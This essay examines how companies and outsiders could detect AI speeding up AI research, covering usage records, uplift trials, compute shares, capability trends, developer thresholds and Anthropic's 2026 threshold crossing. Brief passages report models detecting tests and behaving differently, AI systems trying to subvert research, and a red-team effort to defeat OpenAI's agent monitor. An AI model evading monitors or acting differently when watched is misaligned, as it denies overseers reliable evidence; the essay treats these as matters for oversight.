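Records of how staff use AI show which work they have handed over to it. Chan and colleagues propose software that sorts the activity on researchers' screens, so that a company could see whether researchers were spending less time writing code and more time checking code written by AI. They also suggest keeping a list of what AI systems may do without human approval, such as changing production code or starting a training run, and asking staff how AI contributed to each major decision. Sarma and colleagues would also record the number and length of experiments that AI agents run, the agents' error rates, and the kinds of problems that people delegate to them.

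These records change as automation happens, so they give less notice than tests but are more specific. They can also be misleading. Researchers' time may shift because the company has changed its priorities. A list of permissions may show that people must approve an agent's requests, even if they do so without reading them. Staff may understate AI's part in an important decision to protect their reputations.

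The share of research work that AI does is least informative about the pace of research when it is close to 100%. Suppose AI does 90% of a project instantly and people take as long as before over the remaining 10%. The project goes 10 times as fast. If AI's share rises to 99%, the project goes 100 times as fast, so those 9 extra percentage points multiply its speed by as much as the first 90 did. This example is extreme because it ignores the time that experiments take, but Chan and colleagues also warn that automating the last bottleneck could speed up progress dramatically while barely changing the metrics.

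### Uplift

Trials with volunteers were once the best way for outsiders to measure uplift. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes them as now unreliable, partly because many developers run agents on several tasks at once. Suppose a developer takes 90 minutes to do a task without AI. With three agents working in parallel, each task takes two hours, but she finishes three in that time. A trial that timed each task would show it taking a third longer with AI, although she completes 2.25 times as much work per hour. METR is considering other methods, including automated analysis of the records that coding agents leave.

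Surveys are cheap but depend on people's impressions. In METR's 2025 trial, those impressions were wrong even about the direction of the effect. People may also stop counting a task as part of their job once AI does it, and so omit some of the largest gains. Surveys are more useful if a company repeats the same questions every few months, because some of these errors will stay the same and the trend will still be visible. Forethought recommends extrapolating such trends to judge what the next model will do.

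Chan and colleagues highlight that companies neglect to compare how much AI raises output on capabilities teams and on safety teams. If AI triples the output of capabilities teams but only doubles that of safety teams, both will report gains while safety research falls behind.

### The split of compute and staff

If AI takes over research, a company will probably spend a larger share of its compute on running its own agents and a larger share of its research budget on chips. Companies already track both for planning and accounting, so the data would be easy to collect. OpenAI has published one such figure, reporting that the share of its research compute used to run coding models rose a hundredfold.

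Compute's share of a company's budget can rise even when AI has taken over no additional work. A company that spends $600 million on compute for research and $400 million on staff and everything else has a compute share of 60%. If it then spends another $1 billion on one large training run, the share rises to 80%. Comparing the compute used by internal agents with the compute used to serve customers is more informative, because both would grow if the company were just getting bigger.

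Chan and colleagues expect that headcount could stay high or even rise during automation, as long as people supply something essential, such as research direction. Until AI can do everything, it may make the remaining human work more valuable, and companies may hire more people to do it. Headcount might therefore fall only very late, and an observer who waited for that could miss most of the automation.

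### How long a steeper slope takes to detect

A capability index shows whether this activity is producing better models. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* gives strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, using data from 2023 onward. The best fit used one straight line for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and another for the rest. Reasoning models showed a one-off jump, then a trend two to three times as steep as that of other models. But other curves also fitted well, so Epoch AI could not give a precise growth rate even with several years of data.

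An example with assumed numbers shows how long the delay is when conditions are good. An index has been rising by 15 points a year, and its slope suddenly doubles to 30. Observers know the old trend exactly and know when the change happened. Individual models typically score 2 points above or below the trend. The observers fit a straight line to the scores since the change, and the standard error tells them how far chance typically moves the fitted slope away from the true one:

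standard error = scatter ÷ √(sum of squared distances of the dates from their average)

Four models released two months apart cover half a year. Two of the dates are a quarter of a year from the average and the other two are a twelfth of a year from it:

2 ÷ √(2 × (1/4)² + 2 × (1/12)²) ≈ 5.4 points a year

The slope has risen by 15 points a year, which is 15 ÷ 5.4 ≈ 2.8 standard errors. Chance alone would produce an apparent rise this large about once in 400 tries, so the observers can be fairly confident. If they check after only three months, with three models, they get:

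2 ÷ √(2 × (1/8)²) ≈ 11.3 points a year

The same rise is now only 1.3 standard errors, and chance would produce one that large about 9% of the time. Anyone who checked five companies every quarter and treated a rise of that size as a warning would get nearly two false alarms a year.

Noticing a doubling therefore takes about half a year even in a clean case, and noticing smaller changes takes much longer. If the slope rose by 30%, the low end of what METR considered plausible for Anthropic, observers would need nine models over sixteen months to be as confident. Outsiders also have to wait for each release. If a company releases its models three months after finishing them, outsiders would need about nine months to notice the doubling.

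Forethought proposes that companies continuously measure software progress and disclose it to trusted third parties. One measure is how much less compute a model needs each year to reach the same score. This helps separate better methods from larger training runs, though not completely, because some methods save more compute at larger scales. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison in which the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at one scale and 26 times as efficient with 30 times the compute. A company that only trained larger models could therefore appear to have found better methods.

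### Generation time

Generation time should be the last sign to change, because it falls substantially only when AI has shortened most of the steps from one model to the next. To record it, a company would note when work on each new model began and when that model started helping to build its successor. This would give perhaps only two or three data points a year, and people could disagree about whether a minor update counts as a generation. Release dates are a poor substitute, because a company that releases a model every six months might have gone through two generations in that time or only part of one.

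| Sign | Data | Main sources of error | When it should move | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research skill in tests | Scores and time horizons | Leaked answers; tasks that are tidier than real research | First | Everyone for released models, companies for the rest |
| Use of AI inside companies | Staff time, permissions, delegated work | Changing priorities; rules that differ from practice | As automation happens | Companies and evaluators they admit |
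| Uplift | Trials and staff surveys | Parallel work; who takes part; mistaken impressions | Soon after use grows | Companies; outsiders through volunteers |
| Compute and staff | Compute for internal agents, research budget, headcount | Large training runs; hiring for other reasons | Compute as use grows, headcount possibly very late | Companies; outsiders can make rough estimates |
| Slope of a capability index | Scores and dates of successive models | Scatter between models; saturated tests | Late, with about half a year to detect a doubling | Everyone for released models, after a delay |
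| Generation time | Start and end of each turn of the loop | Few data points; no agreed definition | Last | Companies; the public sees only release dates |

### What hides the signs

According to Toner and colleagues, companies often use new models for their own research before releasing them. During that time, the public can test only the older models, while the newer ones may already be speeding up that research. A company could also decide never to release its best research model, and public tests would then miss it.

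Companies keep the other signs secret. Many leading companies stopped disclosing the compute they use for pretraining in 2024, according to Chan and colleagues. Detailed figures on compute or staff can reveal a company's strategy to its competitors. Sarma and colleagues call disclosure a collective action problem, since a company that reports alone takes the commercial and political risks while its rivals disclose nothing. Reported figures could also be too low, because a company that fears government intervention has a reason to understate automation.

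Models increasingly detect tests and may behave differently during them, so the results may not show what the models would do in ordinary use.

### What the public and governments can see

The public can test released models, record release dates, estimate compute from spending and count researchers on sites such as LinkedIn. These sources provide evidence about both ends of the sequence, skill and results, but little about what happens between them. The post *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* proposes that companies also publish their policies for unreleased models, including how they decide to scale up, and give whistleblowers much stronger protection. These changes would help outsiders learn of broken promises but would not let them measure research speed.

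Governments could require developers to report the missing data. METR's *AI Action Plan comment* advised the US government in 2025 to measure how far leading developers had automated their research. California already requires large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, and the EU's AI Act requires some disclosure of training compute. As Chan and colleagues describe these rules, neither requires developers to report regular figures on automation.

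Chan and colleagues recommend confidential reporting to governments, starting with how companies use compute, the share of research spending that goes to compute, AI's role in major decisions, and incidents in which AI systems tried to subvert research. They suggest governments might collect some of this as industry-wide totals, which would protect commercial secrets but could hide faster progress at a single company. If one of five equally large companies doubled its rate of progress and the others stayed the same, the average would rise by only 20%.

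### What evaluators and companies can see

Outside evaluators see much more when a company cooperates. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen reports on models since 2023. Developers cooperated on twelve, and the other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, which anyone can download.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed whether AI agents might act against the companies that use them. According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, METR tested internal models, surveyed 349 technical staff and wrote a private report for each company. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR published but did not control its conclusions.

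Outside evaluators with access to an AI company have less reason than the company to bias the results of monitoring, and those who visit several companies can compare results across them.

But evaluators work slowly compared with the changes they are looking for. Anthropic issued risk reports in February and August 2026. METR published its review of the first report's automation section on 8 May, according to its *Featured Research*, and its review of the second's on 5 November. A change that began in March would have missed the February report, and the public would have waited eight months for METR's assessment of it. More staff might shorten the delay. Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* quotes a statement that METR and other independent organisations feel "woefully under-resourced compared to the scale and pace of AI development".

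Companies can in principle see every sign in the table for their own models, but they have to build the tools first. Chan and colleagues list time-tracking software, regular surveys and systems for detecting subversion among the work still to be done. Even a company that wants to know how fast it is accelerating may therefore lack earlier records for comparison.

### The embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company, where they can question staff and follow internal data as it arrives. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for them in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed Anthropic to the idea. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match the commitment.

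METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic are the closest thing to this so far, but they began a month before Amodei's essay, so they are weak evidence that the promise changed anything. At OpenAI, one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks trying to defeat the system that monitors the company's agents for misbehaviour. METR announced on 22 October that the pair had found new vulnerabilities. Their work helps show whether OpenAI would catch a misbehaving agent, but it doesn't measure how fast the company's research is accelerating.

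Both projects were temporary. An evaluator who stayed could follow the signs month by month instead of reconstructing a year of progress afterwards. The public would learn of a change sooner only if the evaluator could also publish promptly, with lighter redactions than those in METR's report on Anthropic.

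## Thresholds for acting on the signs

Even an evaluator who could track every sign would have to decide how large a change calls for action. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have tried to settle this in advance with if-then commitments to take stated precautions if AI reaches a stated capability. These commitments are voluntary, and their thresholds for automated AI research differ so much that the same facts could meet one and fall far short of another.

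### What the three developers have promised

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, allows two ways of reaching its threshold. Either Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI progress shows a "dramatic acceleration". An acceleration counts as dramatic if it meets all of these conditions:

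- Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to improve at double the old rate, so that one year brings two years' progress.
- The rate is double both what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest it has sustained without such help, over at least three model generations.
- It is plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or compute.
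- If the trend continues, progress seems likely to accelerate even further.

Because this threshold uses the words "expects" and "plausible", Anthropic can treat it as met before the doubling happens and without proving that AI caused it.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with what they could do in 2024. "Critical" means fully automated AI research. The evidence for it would be either a superhuman AI research scientist or a full generation of improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months.

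Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has separate thresholds for acceleration and automation. In the February 2025 version, the acceleration threshold was AI progress substantially faster than in 2020–2024, for example twice as fast. The September 2025 version compares progress with historical rates but gives no figure. The automation threshold is a model that can do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly the same cost.

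| Developer | Acceleration that counts | Compared with | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2 times | Fastest sustained rate without significant AI help | Security, monitoring and reporting; delay only in some cases |
| OpenAI (Critical) | 5 times, for several months | 2024 | Halt development until suitable safeguards are specified |
| Google DeepMind | "Substantial", once illustrated as 2 times | Historical rates | Tighter security and a review of the safety case |

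METR's main estimate for Anthropic, an acceleration of 1.9, is close to Anthropic's threshold, arguably past Google DeepMind's, and far below OpenAI's Critical level.

Crossing Anthropic's threshold no longer commits the company to stop. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, but it replaced that version in February 2026. It now plans ambitious security projects, complete logs of its AI development and systematic tests of how its models behave. It promises to delay development if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, or strong evidence that all competitors that will soon have one have strong safeguards it has yet to match. Otherwise, it says it would "strongly consider" a pause. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer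 stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace.

### How the baseline and AI's share decide the answer

The choice of baseline can decide whether a company has crossed a threshold. In March 2025, Anthropic compared progress with the average for early 2018 to early 2024, which it roughly estimated as a 35-fold increase in effective compute each year. Two years of that in one would be 35 × 35, or roughly a thousandfold increase. The current policy gives an example in which compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year, a ninefold increase, so double the rate is 9 × 9 = 81-fold. Measured against the old baseline, an 81-fold year is an acceleration of only:

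log 81 ÷ log 35 ≈ 1.24

The same year of progress would meet the doubling condition in the current example but fall far short of it under the 2025 wording.

Anthropic must also exclude from the baseline any period in which AI already helped significantly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's index rose by 8 points a year until early 2024, by 15 points a year until October 2025, and by 28.5 points a year since. If people were responsible for the progress in the middle period, the baseline is 15 points a year and the acceleration is 28.5 ÷ 15 = 1.9. If AI already contributed significantly then, the baseline drops to 8 and the acceleration rises to about 3.6. So a company that credits AI with more of its past progress also calculates a larger acceleration today.

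Epoch AI found in April 2026 that reasoning models drove the earlier acceleration in its measures. People developed the methods behind those models, which is some reason to keep the faster period in the baseline, though it doesn't rule out help from AI.

AI's share of the current acceleration matters too. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the extra pace. With a total acceleration of 1.9, the extra pace is 0.9 of the old rate, so AI alone would take progress to:

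1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72

| Total acceleration | With AI's contribution alone, if its share is 50% | With AI's contribution alone, if its share is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.15 | 1.24 |
| 1.9 | 1.45 | 1.72 |
| 2.0 | 1.50 | 1.80 |
| 3.0 | 2.00 | 2.60 |

The policy requires only that the total rate of progress doubles and that AI is plausibly a substantial cause, so a total acceleration of 2.0 is enough. If it required AI to double progress by itself, and AI accounted for 80% of the added progress, the threshold would be 2.25. METR's estimate of 1.9 falls just short of 2.0, but its confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 extends well above it.

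Anthropic has reworded this threshold four times since adding it in October 2024. In April 2026, it clarified that AI has to double the rate of progress, because readers could have taken the earlier wording to mean doubling researchers' productivity. Doubling the rate of progress is harder: in the earlier example where research accounts for half of progress, doubling the speed of research makes progress only 1.5 times as fast.

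The July revision also ruled out cases where AI only offsets a slowdown. Suppose that progress would have slowed to half its old rate without AI, and AI brings it back to the old rate. AI has then doubled the speed of progress compared with what it would have been, but Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed. This makes sense for a threshold meant to mark the start of runaway acceleration, since a steady rate suggests that growing difficulty is still cancelling out AI's help. But a company could come to depend heavily on AI to do its research without ever crossing the threshold.

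The revision took effect a week before the 15 July cut-off for the models in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it made the change because the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". That is believable, given how much the baseline alone can change the answer, but outsiders have reason to be wary when a company redefines a threshold it is approaching.

An earlier promise would have made such changes harder. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that in 2023 Anthropic committed to defining "warning sign evaluations" for the next level of risk before it trained models at the current one. By May 2025 the policy had general thresholds for the next level but no such detailed tests. According to its changelog, Anthropic moved away from fixed tests in 2024 because they may miss new risks or raise the alarm too early.

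### Did Anthropic recognise the sign in time?

In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold at the time, the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. But it wrote that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

In a review published in May, METR found that the evidence in Anthropic's risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. METR accepted the conclusion based on other evidence, but would probably have disagreed with it based on the report alone. It recommended that Anthropic report more leading indicators, which change before AI progress does.

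An assessment can correctly find that a model is unable to automate research and still miss that progress at the company that made it has sped up. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers Opus 4.6 and less capable models, but not the stronger Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had already announced. METR later estimated that progress at Anthropic had been running faster for about seven months by then.

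In spring 2026, Todd thought the world might be seeing the start of an acceleration driven by Anthropic, but that it was "too early to tell". Anthropic's figures were ambiguous. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above a trend line that rises 13.6 points a year, which put it about five months ahead of the trend. But Opus 4.7, a less capable model released soon afterwards, scored within about a point of the line.

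Anthropic's public position then changed quickly:

| Date in 2026 | Source | Position |
|---|---|---|
| August | Risk report | Threshold not crossed; acceleration below 2 |
| September | Opus 5.5 system card | Acceleration of at least 1.5 |
| October | Haiku 5.5 system card | Acceleration of about 1.7 |
| 5 November | METR | Acceleration of about 1.9 |
| 9 November | Mythos 5.2 system card | This model has not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
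| 10 November | Second amendment to the share prospectus | Anthropic has met the threshold |

The estimated pace of progress rose from 1.5 to 1.9 times the old rate in the six weeks between the Opus card and METR's report. Most of the rise probably reflects people finding out about an acceleration that had already happened, since progress is very unlikely to have sped up that much in six weeks. The Opus figure was also a minimum, and METR had newer models to work with.

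Ajeya Cotra, whom Zvi quotes, judged before Anthropic's own announcement that the company had already crossed the threshold. Although 1.9 is less than 2, the policy counts expected progress as well as observed progress, and METR saw a significant risk of further acceleration, so her judgement doesn't depend on rounding up.

Anthropic had to file a prospectus before selling shares to the public. In the first amended version, it said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). Anthropic also said in the filing that it had not always identified a significant acceleration immediately and might fail to recognise one in time in the future, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which summarises a TechCrunch article.

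The second amendment announced that Anthropic had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". Zinner points out that this doesn't contradict the Mythos 5.2 system card from the day before, because the card assesses one model while the prospectus describes where the company's research is heading. The distinction matters because Anthropic's policy requires an external review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a model that has crossed the threshold. If only the company has crossed it, the wording leaves room to argue that no review is due yet.

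A prospectus is also an odd place to disclose that a safety threshold has been crossed. Companies have legal reasons to list serious risks in one, and investors may treat this risk as good news. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz's close reading of the original filing, describes recursive self-improvement as Anthropic's core business plan, on which it says its ability to compete depends. The report that Sam McCandlish promised on 5 November would have been a more suitable place. He said in a statement in ETV Bharat that it would cover where Anthropic stood relative to its policy. Five days after that promise, Anthropic disclosed in the prospectus that the threshold had been crossed.

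Anthropic's announcement that it had met the threshold came about thirteen months after METR's estimated start of the acceleration. That gap overstates the delay in recognising the crossing, since establishing a doubling may take a year or so of data. Measured from 15 July, when METR thinks the models may already have crossed the threshold, the delay was about seventeen weeks. Even that is long when a company might finish a new generation of models in six months. But a closed loop has not formed, so the recognition still came in time if the aim is to warn people before one does.

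### Is there a fire alarm for AI?

Recognising a sign is only useful if people then act on it. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky argued that no milestone would make them do so. He began with a 1960s experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where people were filling in forms. Of those who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, but in groups of three strangers, someone reported it only 38% of the time. Each person saw the others sitting calmly and took this as evidence that nothing was wrong.

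Yudkowsky thinks a fire alarm works mainly by creating common knowledge. Everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so people can leave without looking foolish. Smoke is evidence of a fire, but it doesn't have this social effect. He expected AI milestones to be like smoke, because people could always explain why the latest result did not mean much, and experts would disagree until very late.

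Experts can also be wrong about their own work. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, and the brothers built a working aeroplane two years later. Yudkowsky described asking a panel of AI experts to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. One named a score of 80% to 90% on Winograd schemas, which are tests that require common sense to work out what a word such as "it" refers to. Language models passed 90% in 2019, around the time the two years ran out.

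Katja Grace, who studies AI forecasts, disputed much of this in *Beyond Fire Alarms* (2021). She doubts that real fire alarms work as Yudkowsky describes, since people often ignore them. She also thinks that people can respond to mounting evidence without a single signal that everyone accepts. Public statements and surveys of experts can gradually make concern respectable. On this view, people who want action should make it easier to speak up instead of concluding that no sign will be enough.

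Another reply is to use if-then commitments, in which people agree beforehand to treat a milestone as an alarm, even though they may not agree on what it means when it arrives. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compares early commitments to the first version of a product, which companies release before it is polished and then improve. He thinks waiting for research to establish exactly which precautions are justified could easily take decades.

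Reactions in 2026 partly support Yudkowsky. METR's report changed some minds. Luisa Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast on AI and other global problems, called it possibly "the scariest AI report I've ever seen" and summarized it in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* In Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026), the RAND researcher Rachel Steratore said now was the time to prepare. But people disagreed about what to do. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI had supported Amodei's September call for a slowdown, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, opposed it.

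On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. He also proposed a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account from Freedom Bunker, quotes an AI company founder who objected that Amodei had thought about how to control AI but not how to control the officials who would regulate it. The founder also thought the rules would protect large companies from competition. Google had released four frontier models since mid-October, and one of its managers had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement.

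The people objecting to Amodei's plan had noticed the signs that AI was speeding up AI research, and few of them seem to have been waiting for others to admit it. They disagreed about the remedy, or stood to lose if they slowed down while others didn't. Making the signs common knowledge wouldn't resolve either problem. Amodei himself called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

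The experience of 2026 is also a weak test of the if-then reply, because Anthropic's threshold committed nobody else to anything, and it is unclear whether the threshold changed what Anthropic did. The delay became public twenty days after the company said it had crossed the threshold, but Anthropic's policy did not require a delay, and Amodei attributed it to the need for better security and alignment.

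### False alarms and late ones

Acting too early has real costs. Karnofsky warns that premature rules could be badly designed and hold back useful progress. Acting too late could mean that AI systems design their successors before anyone can check whether they are safe. If being late costs L and acting needlessly costs F, then acting is worthwhile when the probability p that the danger is real satisfies:

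p > F ÷ (F + L)

Suppose that being late does 20 times as much harm as a needless six-week delay. The delay is then worthwhile if the probability of danger is above 1 ÷ 21, or about 5%. A long shutdown that does half as much harm as being late is worthwhile only if the probability is above 1 ÷ 3, or about 33%. Nobody knows the true amounts of harm, but the calculation shows why a single threshold is a poor guide. Mild precautions should start on weak evidence, and drastic ones should wait for stronger evidence. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that it may be sensible to add earlier, more easily measured thresholds for milder precautions.

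The harm from a false alarm also depends on who has to respond. A company that delays alone may lose its lead, but if its rivals have to wait equally long, they all keep their positions. This is the main advantage of a common rule over a company's private threshold, although a national law would not bind competitors abroad. Amodei says Chinese models are rarely more than six to twelve months behind the leading American ones.

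Some precautions don't depend on recognising an acceleration. According to Freedom Bunker, a new Anthropic model that is more capable than its predecessors must now wait 14 days before it can help develop later models, though it may do safety work immediately. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days, with extensions if a qualified agency asks for them.

Suppose a generation takes 180 days. A 14-day wait would lengthen it by at most 8%, and a 90-day wait by at most 50%. The increase could be smaller because people and older models can continue the research during the wait. If AI later cuts the generation time to 30 days, a 90-day wait could make each generation up to four times as long. The rule therefore slows research least when generations are long, which is also when a false alarm is most likely, and most when they are short. Like the three-month floor in the earlier example,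 it would give people a fixed period to examine each new model but would not limit how much better that model could be.
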